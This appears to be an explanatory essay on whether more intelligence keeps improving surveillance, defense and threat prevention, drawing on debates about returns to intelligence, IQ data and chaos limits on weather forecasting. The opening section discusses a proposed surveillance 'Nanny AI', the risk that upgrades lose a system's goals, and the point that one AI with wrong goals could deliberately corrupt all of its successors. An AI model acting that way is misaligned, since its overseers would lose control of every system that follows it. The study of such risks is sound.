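# Whether more intelligence keeps improving surveillance, defense and threat prevention

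## What it means for a protective task to stop benefiting from intelligence

A protective system is an advanced AI whose task is to detect, block and prevent large-scale threats, such as engineered pandemics or attacks on the infrastructure that keeps people alive. Nobody has built one, but the proposal is older than today's AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would hold dangerous technologies in check and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

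Goertzel wanted his proposed Nanny AI to have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. He reasoned that nobody knows how to make a system keep its goals while it radically improves itself, whereas building a system that stays roughly as it is would be just a very large engineering job. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon held that a safe version would still require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. More recently, Ord (2026) pointed out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that where each AI builds the next, a single one with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all that follow.

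Each time a protective system upgrades, it must ensure that its successor still has the goal of protecting people. A system that stops upgrading avoids the risk of losing that goal, but gives up the ability it would have gained. If more intelligence adds little to protection beyond some level of ability, the system can stop at that level and lose little. If there is no such level, stopping leaves people less safe than they could have been, perhaps much less.

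### Ceilings, headroom and saturation

Intelligence here means cognitive ability. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, that must still obey the laws of physics. This definition is useful because a weaker reasoner cannot do anything that such a superintelligence cannot.

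It also leaves out laboratories, sensors, raw materials and time, which are not cognitive ability and which a reasoner may lack. Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could still lose an unbalanced game. Such a reasoner might also fail at some predictions, for instance in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow very fast.

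Q(I) denotes how well a task turns out when a system of intelligence I performs it, with everything else held fixed. The *returns to intelligence* are the improvement in Q as I rises. The *ceiling* is the best Q that any reasoner could reach with the given data, resources and physical laws, and the *headroom* is the gap between present performance and that ceiling. *Saturation* is the point beyond which more intelligence improves Q only negligibly.

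The condition "everything else held fixed" is important. A station might test a city's wastewater for new diseases once a week. A new disease can arrive on any day, so the next sample is on average three and a half days away. If analysis takes another two days, the average warning comes five and a half days after the disease arrives. A more intelligent system might cut the analysis to a minute, reducing the average delay to about three and a half days. More intelligence could not reduce it further, because analyzing last week's sample cannot reveal a disease that arrived this morning. Sampling is the *limiting factor*, an input other than intelligence whose shortage holds the result down.

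Sampling every day instead would cut the average wait to half a day, which would move the ceiling. The ceiling therefore depends on the task's inputs as well as the task itself. This complicates any claim that a task has saturated, because a more capable system might be better at persuading the city to pay for daily samples.

Saturation is also a stronger condition than diminishing returns. If Q grew with the logarithm of I, each extra unit of intelligence would add less than the one before, but Q would still rise without limit. Whether returns diminish also depends partly on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale used to rate players but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is the logarithm of the underlying strength. But if no reasoner can bring the average warning below three and a half days,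 that ceiling holds whatever units are used to measure reasoners.

(Ord mostly uses "ceiling" for a limit on an AI's own intelligence, which might come from its training data or from the best possible chip. A task can flatten out long before the machine performing it does.)

Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons a task can leave little room to outperform humans. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a careful child never loses, and a superintelligence can do no better. Or the task may be so hard that nobody can do it very well, which they call a "low ceiling". Their example is weather forecasting, where simulations more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate record.

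More intelligence adds little in either case, so the decision about whether to upgrade is the same, but the consequences for the people being protected are very different. If the system has mastered an easy task, they are safe. If it has reached a low ceiling, they may still die, even though no system could do better. Evidence that a task has saturated therefore doesn't show that the danger has passed. Where the ceiling is low, the remaining hope is to change the inputs or choose a different task.

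### Surveillance, defense and threat prevention

"Protection" covers at least three jobs. Surveillance means noticing a threat, defense means blocking it or limiting the harm, and threat prevention means stopping it from forming in the first place. A single danger can call for all of them. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, considers someone who assembles several pandemic viruses from synthetic DNA and releases them at once in busy airports, and proposes measures of each kind:

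- For surveillance, untargeted sequencing. Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular known germs, so that anything spreading exponentially shows up, including agents that nobody has seen before.
- For defense, reliable protective equipment for essential workers, together with overhead germicidal lamps that can reduce airborne and surface pathogens by more than 90 percent within seconds.
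- For prevention, screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA on request check whether an order would help to build a dangerous virus. Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

More intelligence might help sequencing detect a new pathogen from fainter traces. It might also improve the design of lamps, but somebody would still have to manufacture and install them. In screening, it might help recognise an order that a customer had disguised. In 2022, however, Esvelt thought it was easy to find suppliers outside the industry group that screens its orders, and those suppliers presumably did not screen at all. Even a perfect screener at the member companies would not stop an order placed elsewhere. Esvelt's estimate depends heavily on screening being universal, and achieving that is as much a matter of law and commerce as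 of intelligence.

The level of ability that suffices for one task also depends on how well the others are going. Good prevention lowers the standard that surveillance and defense must meet. Esvelt wants to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials because detection and defense take years to build.

### Nature and opponents

Esvelt's scenario has a person behind it, and this changes the mathematics. How an attack turns out depends on the defender and on the attacker both. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write this as a contest function:

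E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, S is some measure of the attack's success, and E[S] is its expected value, or average over the possible chance outcomes. The function gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. Investments may be money or capabilities, and intelligence enters the model as a capability. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool for finding software flaws as equivalent to more effort spent looking for them.

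In the simplest of the contest functions economists use, the attacker's chance of success is A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's strength and D is the defender's. If A is fixed at 1, the defender loses half the time with D = 1, a tenth of the time with D = 9, and one time in a hundred with D = 99. Multiplying D by another hundred gains less than one percentage point, so defense has saturated as long as A stays fixed. But if A also rises to 99 when D is 99, the attacker's chance of success returns to one half. A claim that defense has saturated therefore has to specify how A changes as D grows.

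A natural threat does not adapt while defenders study it. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguishes an Augustinian devil, which is only the measure of our own ignorance, from a Manichaean devil, an opponent who bluffs and changes policy on finding that we have begun to understand it. Scientists face the first kind, because nature may be hard to decode but its laws do not change in response, so a solved problem stays solved. Wiener judges that a scientist's success depends on their best moments, whereas a chess player's depends more on their worst, because an alert adversary will punish a single mistake.

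*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that a defender with limited resources should concentrate them on the highest-impact sites when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the worst case when the threat is an adversary. In an invented example, site X would suffer damage of 10 and site Y damage of 8. Each unit of protection reduces the damage by 3 at X and by 1 at Y, and the defender has two units. If a storm is equally likely to strike either site, both units should go to X, which makes the damages 4 and 8, an average of 6. But an adversary who can see this will attack Y and do damage of 8. Against the adversary, it is better to put one unit at each site, so that the damage is 7 wherever the attack comes.

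Experience with accidents is therefore a poor guide to attacks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this criticism of methods that engineers developed for machinery. Unlike a machine part that fails, a terrorist researches the options first. The same problem applies to disease. As Esvelt notes, animal viruses do not jump to humans in several airports at once, whereas an attacker could release a virus in several.

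A ceiling on the underlying skill is also less reassuring when there is an opponent, because it may hurt a protector that relies on being ahead. Goertzel's machine was supposed to be safe from cleverer rivals because it would supervise humans much as a person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. That argument depends on the machine having a lead, which a ceiling takes away. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when performance in a field nears its maximum, the front-runner can gain little more, others catch up, and the outcome then depends on whether the capability inherently favors attack or defense. For example, a very capable predictor of protein structures might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone had designed with a somewhat weaker one.

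### The choice of measure

The remaining variable is S, the measure of success, and it is easy to choose a measure that gives any answer one wants. Suppose a protective system faces ten serious attacks a year for a century, stops each one with the same probability, and must never fail.

| Share of attacks stopped | Expected failures in a century | Chance of a century without failure |
|---|---|---|
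| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the third column comes after the top row, where the first column has only one percentage point left to gain. Someone who looked only at the first column would wrongly conclude that the task was already saturated at that row. The third column eventually flattens too, because little room remains above 99 percent, but it flattens far later than the first, and later still for a system that must last a thousand years.

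Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same effect in language models. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the number of steps H it can complete before its chance of a flawless run drops to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, while one that is 99.9 percent accurate has the same chance of completing about 693. In the experiments, models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown no further benefit from size, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns.

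The formula and the table both assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues found that this assumption fails for the models they tested, which made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. It would also fail for attacks, because attackers learn from failed attempts and defenders fix the weaknesses that successful ones exploited. The table's figures are therefore not forecasts, but the gap between its columns would remain even if they were somewhat off.

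Ord describes an extreme version, in which a machine's average time between failures can go to infinity as its reliability reaches 100 percent. The same progress is then unlimited on the first measure but has only reached the maximum on the second.

Ord is unsure whether there is any fact about which scale is the natural one for intelligence in general, but a protective task has a purpose that can guide the choice of measure. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the right measure is the chance of getting through the whole period without one, and the share of attacks stopped matters only because it affects that chance. If failures are survivable, the amount of damage may be a better measure, and a system that lets more attacks through but contains them well could perform better than one that stops more attacks. Writers on computer security have not settled on one measure. *The Impact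 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists damage, vulnerability and difficulty among the things that people have meant by the balance between attack and defense.

### The main positions

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that some abilities, above all prediction, have low limits that no amount of intelligence can raise. Commenters on the essay's LessWrong copy reply that there is still ample room to outperform humans, because a capable system can prepare for whatever happens instead of predicting it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that, in many cases, growing investment by both attackers and defenders will favor attackers at first and defenders later. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models attackers who adapt to each new defense and so reduce its value.

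## The general debate over returns to cognitive ability

The best-known debate about returns to intelligence is over whether AI systems will soon become far more intelligent than people. A protective system deciding whether to upgrade needs to know something else, namely how much better it would do its job afterward. Let R be the resources that go into improving a system, I the intelligence that results, and Q, as before, how well the task turns out. Then

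dQ/dR = (dQ/dI) × (dI/dR)

Here dI/dR is how much intelligence another unit of resources adds, and dQ/dI is how much another unit of intelligence improves the task. Either can be large while the other is small. A system might easily double its intelligence and still give no earlier warning to a city that samples its wastewater once a week. Or each gain might take years of work but save thousands of lives. The case for stopping rests mainly on dQ/dI, while dI/dR affects how many resources an upgrade would take.

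### How hard it is to build more intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates this as a question about reinvestment and borrows k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1. The first human-made reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

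The corresponding k for an AI measures whether each improvement in intelligence produces enough further improvement to keep the process growing. If an amount of cognitive work w produces an improvement of only log(w), reinvesting it gives log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon levels off. Yudkowsky calls this the "intelligence fizzle" and expects the opposite, a k well above 1. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, describes an intermediate case. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth over time T is roughly T log(T), barely faster than linear.

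Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth will slow, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and only huge increases in labor and capital kept chips improving at the usual pace. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the program would run only ten times faster.

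These arguments are about dI/dR, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that a slightly more intelligent protective system would save many more lives. Thorstad says that believers in an intelligence explosion must separately explain why a vastly more intelligent agent would have "impressive and godlike powers". That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that the agent would lack them.

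Some of Thorstad's evidence does concern tasks. Thompson and colleagues, whose survey he cites, found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. But they measured dQ/dR, the product of the two factors, and we can't tell from it which factor is small. The product also depends on the scale, as Ord's point about chess ratings showed.

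The drug industry is closer to a protective system's work. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and holds that cleverer researchers would face the same difficulty. A system that has to keep finding new treatments will therefore probably need more thought for each one than for the last. The extra thought may still be worthwhile, because the next drug may save as many people as any before it.

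Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that more thinking remained useful to humans. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If further thinking no longer helped humans survive and reproduce, the brain would evolve to use less energy and shrink, much as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when efficient bulbs become available. But brains grew over the course of human evolution. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains must have made more thinking possible, and that more thinking must have led to more offspring.

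This is evidence about dQ/dI, but Q here is reproductive success, which combines hunting, alliances and everything else our ancestors did. Some of the reward for thinking presumably came from outwitting other people, whose brains were growing too, and that reward is absent when the threat is a storm. Yudkowsky also allows that the returns may have leveled off in the recent past, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

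### Chollet's optimal bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, doubts that intelligence can improve much beyond the human level. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the conversion is from experience to models that work in new situations. The ratio has a maximum because no reasoner can learn more from data than the data contain.

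A coin shows how such a bound works. The example comes from MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in which Yudkowsky answered an earlier essay of Chollet's. A simple rule due to Laplace predicts the next flip from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails,

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips. After that, even a reasoner who knew the bias from the start can do almost no better.

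Now suppose the sequence alternates between heads and tails without end. Laplace's rule keeps giving a probability of about one half and is right about half the time, while a person who notices the alternation is right nearly every time. The rule is therefore far below the ceiling here, though it was at the ceiling in the first sequence. A forecaster who knew only Laplace's rule could not tell the two sequences apart, because both would look like a steady frequency plus unavoidable error.

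Nobody in this debate disputes that a bound exists, but that does not settle how close people are to it on any particular task. Sotala makes this point about prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He grants that noise accumulates and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, but he sees no reason to think humans are near the limit, and he expects that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

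Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well (weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots) or badly (court judges, stockbrokers, intelligence analysts). Much of the difference seems to come from feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and faces the same kind of problem again. Intelligence analysts do the work on the list that is most like a protective system's. Their poor record might mean that a better learner could do much more with the same reports, but it might equally mean that analysts get too little feedback for anyone to learn the job, however intelligent. Sotala's reply rebuts a bad argument that the limit on performance is close, but showing that a given task leaves room for improvement takes evidence about that task.

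In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. Noahpinion cites this as a sign that machines are now smarter than people, but notes that employment and daily life look much as they did before. The effects may just be slow to spread, but so far an enormous gain in mathematics has brought only a modest gain in the economy.

Chollet concedes that machines will also have greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of the same benefits from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but cannot help its owner think about more than about seven at once, so the owner will miss any pattern that exists only among all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of all their parts. AlphaFold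 also supports Chollet's point, however, since it is itself a tool that people built and now use.

Groups of people have a similar problem because, as Noahpinion points out, colleagues can share only ideas simple enough to put into words, whereas a machine could work directly with patterns too diffuse to explain. At least in chess, adding more people is evidently a poor substitute for having a better player. MIRI's reply cites a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum.

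For a protective system, Chollet's concession restores much of the potential for improvement that the bound ruled out. Heninger and Johnson's definition of superintelligence, which sets the ceiling in this debate, includes computing power, memory and bandwidth. A system that learned no more from each DNA sequence than a biologist does, but read a million of them in a few hours, would be far more capable in the sense that matters for protection. If tools can supply this advantage, as Chollet thinks, the system might also avoid some of the risk of upgrading, because it could add a tool without rebuilding the part of itself that holds its goals.

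### What happens at the top of the human range

People differ in measured intelligence, so we can check whether more of it keeps helping. In an earlier essay quoted in Mind Matters (2018), Chollet writes that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. About 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and Chollet asks how many of them will solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

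This argument doesn't account for the number of people with scores in the 120s and 130s, which is more than 600 million on the usual bell curve. Suppose they produced a hundred great scientists and the 50,000 produced only one. Each of the 50,000 would still have been over a hundred times as likely to become a great scientist.

A proper test measures people's ability first and then follows what happens to them. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life for 48,558 people from four representative American and British studies, the earliest beginning in 1957. It looked for a point at which more ability stopped helping or began to hurt, and found practically none. Depending on the outcome, ability explained between 0.2 and about 26 percent of the differences between people, and where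 it mattered, the relation was close to a straight line. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs its own psychological surveys, likewise found that the strength of the link between IQ and outcomes differed only slightly among people of low, average and high IQ, except for a score for being a good employee.

Even a sample of 48,558 people includes only about five from the top ten-thousandth of the population, too few to show much about the extreme. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which was designed for that range. Researchers gave the SAT, an American college entrance test, to children of about 12, because ordinary school tests were too easy to separate the most able. They then followed the children for decades. Those in the top quarter of the top 1 percent went on to earn more doctorates, publish more research and obtain more patents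 than those in the bottom quarter. Because the top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 135, this is direct evidence against a plateau at 130.

Data from Sweden seem to show the opposite. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the pay of about 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed flat at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Big Think concluded from Swedish research of this kind that ability raises a person's earnings only up to a point.

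That lesson does not follow, because the average ability of people at a given income can level off or fall even when average income keeps rising with ability. Imagine three groups of 1,000 people, with low, middling and high ability, who earn €30,000, €40,000 and €50,000. In each group, ten people also gain €200,000 by luck. The richest thirty people come equally from all three groups, so their average ability is middling, while everyone who earns exactly €50,000 has high ability. The richest therefore score lower than the people just below them, even though each step up in ability adds €10,000 for lucky and unlucky people alike. The Swedish plateau does show that something other than ability, such as luck or family background, largely decides who gets to the very top.

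### Mayors, chief executives and doctors

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman base an argument about AI on other Swedish figures, from a comparison by Dal Bó and colleagues of the military test scores of men in various occupations. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
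|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

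Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top thousandth of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. In fact leaders score below doctors, even though several kinds of leader earn more than doctors do. Barak and Edelman say this supports their view that cognitive skill helps less as plans reach further into the future. If they are right, an AI would have a large advantage over human engineers but only a small one over human chief executives. Another possible explanation for the scores is that companies are hiring the wrong people, but Barak and Edelman find this implausible given how much companies pay.

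The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion, though the comparison with doctors is striking. The Swedish test has a nine-point scale, and the top score of 9 is only about two standard deviations above the mean, so the executives could not have averaged three standard deviations above it, however brilliant they were. Their scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, as one would expect if ability helped.

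Above all, the table describes who gets into each occupation. Unlike voters, medical schools select for high marks. Learning what ability contributes to leadership would require comparing how similar companies fared under more and less able executives, and the table has no data on that.

Pay is also a poor guide to the returns to cognitive ability. A large company may pay its chief executive three times what a doctor earns because the executive's decisions affect more money, not necessarily because they take more skill. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent, which is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a small improvement in a system that protects everyone could be very valuable, even if returns to intelligence look unimpressive in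 an ordinary job.

### From people to machines

All of this evidence comes from a narrow range. An IQ score measures a person's position relative to other people, so it has no clear meaning for a mind outside the human population. MIRI's reply compares humans to cars of the same model, with the same engine and slight differences in size and ornament. John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, did not have a brain even twice the normal size, so comparing him with an average person reveals little about a mind with a hundred times the hardware. Comparing clever and dull chimpanzees would likewise not have revealed that a related species could reach the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human players after three days.

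The same narrowness counts against optimistic extrapolation. The straight line that Brown, Wai and Chabris found might continue far above the human range or bend just beyond it. Go also has exact rules, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but nobody can practice responding to an engineered pandemic that way.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also less clear than it looks, because people may owe their advantage less to individual intelligence than to passing on knowledge, as Barak and Edelman suggest. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that much of the gain came from crossing a threshold that a species can cross only once, when language let knowledge build up across generations. But he doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every threshold. Machines that could copy skills perfectly to one another might cross the next one.

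None of these findings gives a general value for dQ/dI, and there probably isn't one. The value depends on whether a task's remaining errors are like those of the biased coin or the alternating coin. It also depends on what the task needs besides intelligence, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls limiting factors.

Even the idea of a single sufficient level of intelligence may be mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* says that discussions of AI often assume all minds fit on one scale, from less intelligent to more. Today's systems fit that scale badly because their abilities are very uneven. A protective system might already read wastewater samples as well as the data allow and still have much to learn about designing vaccines. Whether to risk an upgrade would then depend on which task's failures were causing deaths.

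## How chaos limits the prediction of threats

Chaos is the best-understood reason to think that no protective system will ever know a year ahead where every flood and storm will strike. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two states that look identical soon lead to quite different futures. Even a system that reasoned perfectly and knew the laws of physics perfectly would still have to rely on inexact measurements of the starting state.

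### Why better measurement gains so little time

Let δ be the error in the measurement of the starting state. If errors grow at a constant rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, then after a time t the error is

error(t) = δ e^(λt)

It doubles every ln(2)/λ. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time T at which that happens:

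T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the error from guessing the long-run average, T is the *forecast horizon*, beyond which the forecast is no better than that guess.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather prediction, puts λ at about 0.35 to 0.5 per day for the fastest-growing errors in the atmosphere, so they double in roughly one and a half to two days. With a doubling time of two days, a forecast lasts about 13 days if the starting error is a hundredth of the tolerated error, and about 27 days if it is a ten-thousandth. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the ratio Δ/δ, which is why Heninger and Johnson describe the returns to reducing the initial uncertainty as only logarithmic.

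A more intelligent forecaster can design better instruments, extract more from the readings and correct mistakes in the model. But λ is a property of the system, so no forecaster can change it just by observing and thinking.

In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Heninger gives the example of a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm and is at least L = 5 cm from the others. A player wants to keep the ball among the disks as long as possible. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk, the ball hits a slightly different part of the curved surface, where the angle differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. After traveling the distance L to the next disk, it is off by at least (2L/R)d, or 5d,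 so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometer (about one atom) | 11.9 |

An error the size of an atom grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it reaches 2.4 cm, enough to turn a hit on the center of a disk into a complete miss. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces.

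The prediction time T keeps rising as the measurement error δ shrinks, so the logarithm alone sets no limit. In pinball, the limit comes from quantum mechanics. Measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom makes its velocity less certain, so the prediction still fails after about the same number of bounces. The geometry is easy, so a superintelligence and a good student with the same camera would make the same forecast.

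### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured chaotic threat. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

However, how quickly a forecast error doubles depends on the size of the structure it affects. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that errors in small structures such as thunderstorms double within minutes. These errors then spread to larger structures. If forecasters eliminated every large error, the small ones would remain and grow much faster, so each improvement in measurement gains less time than the last. If the first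 tenfold improvement added five days to the forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it would limit how far ahead anyone could forecast long before measurements had to reach the scale of individual atoms.

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), looked for this ceiling in a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. They started it from five slightly different versions of the weather on June 26, 2021, and timed how long the five runs took to drift apart by a set amount. They repeated this with smaller and smaller differences, from the size of today's measurement errors down to a thousandth of that. The time rose steadily with the logarithm of the improvement, as the formula predicts, until the differences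 were about a tenth of today's errors. Below that, it leveled off at 12 to 13 days.

The exact figure depends on how much drift Selz and Craig chose to tolerate, and a single date is a small sample. Other physics-based studies that Vonich and Hakim cite give somewhat longer limits, of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. If these models are right, weather forecasts can still improve somewhat, and another tenfold reduction in error would achieve most of that improvement. One of the cited studies estimated that such a reduction would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

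### Do AI weather models move the limit?

AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather instead of solving the equations, and they have improved everyday forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts operationally in 2025. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that their errors are 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of its conventional model out to 15 days, and that rainfall forecasts gain up to one day of lead time. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports up to an extra day of warning. These gains are about as large as the formula implies. With λ between 0.35 and 0.5 per day, a 15 percent smaller error adds eight to eleven hours of lead time.

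Vonich and Hakim made a much larger claim, that the atmosphere is predictable about a month ahead, at least in its large features. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, an AI weather model, step by step until its forecast came as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a subset of 61 cases fitted over 32 days, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim argued that if some starting state leads to a good forecast a month ahead, the atmosphere must be predictable that far ahead.

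Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes rather than errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent.

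In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states for 36 dates unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent when they adjusted only the starting states and 80 percent when they adjusted both. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong to begin with. When they accepted only those changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, the reduction in GraphCast's error from adjusting the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 percent. They now say they are uncertain whether their earlier result is evidence of a longer limit. I think these numbers support their uncertainty, and a limit of a month remains unproven.

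AI models may also be unsuited to answering the question. Selz and Craig ran the same experiment on six of them. Some, including Pangu-Weather, showed no limit: each reduction in the starting error extended the forecast by the same amount of time, as in the simple formula. Others leveled off, at around 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but because of numerical noise. In two models the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones, so it did not reflect a limit in the real atmosphere. They conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this subject.

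*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, with 50 forecasts from each. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the rapid early growth of small errors was missing. The evidence for this absence is limited because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models started with differences between forecasts that were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth could have shown rapid growth at that scale, and it did not.

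*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without the errors they cause. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may arise because a two-day forecast takes 48 one-hour steps instead of two 24-hour steps, and each step adds its own error. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a much simpler artificial system, where they knew the true equations and could control what the training data contained.

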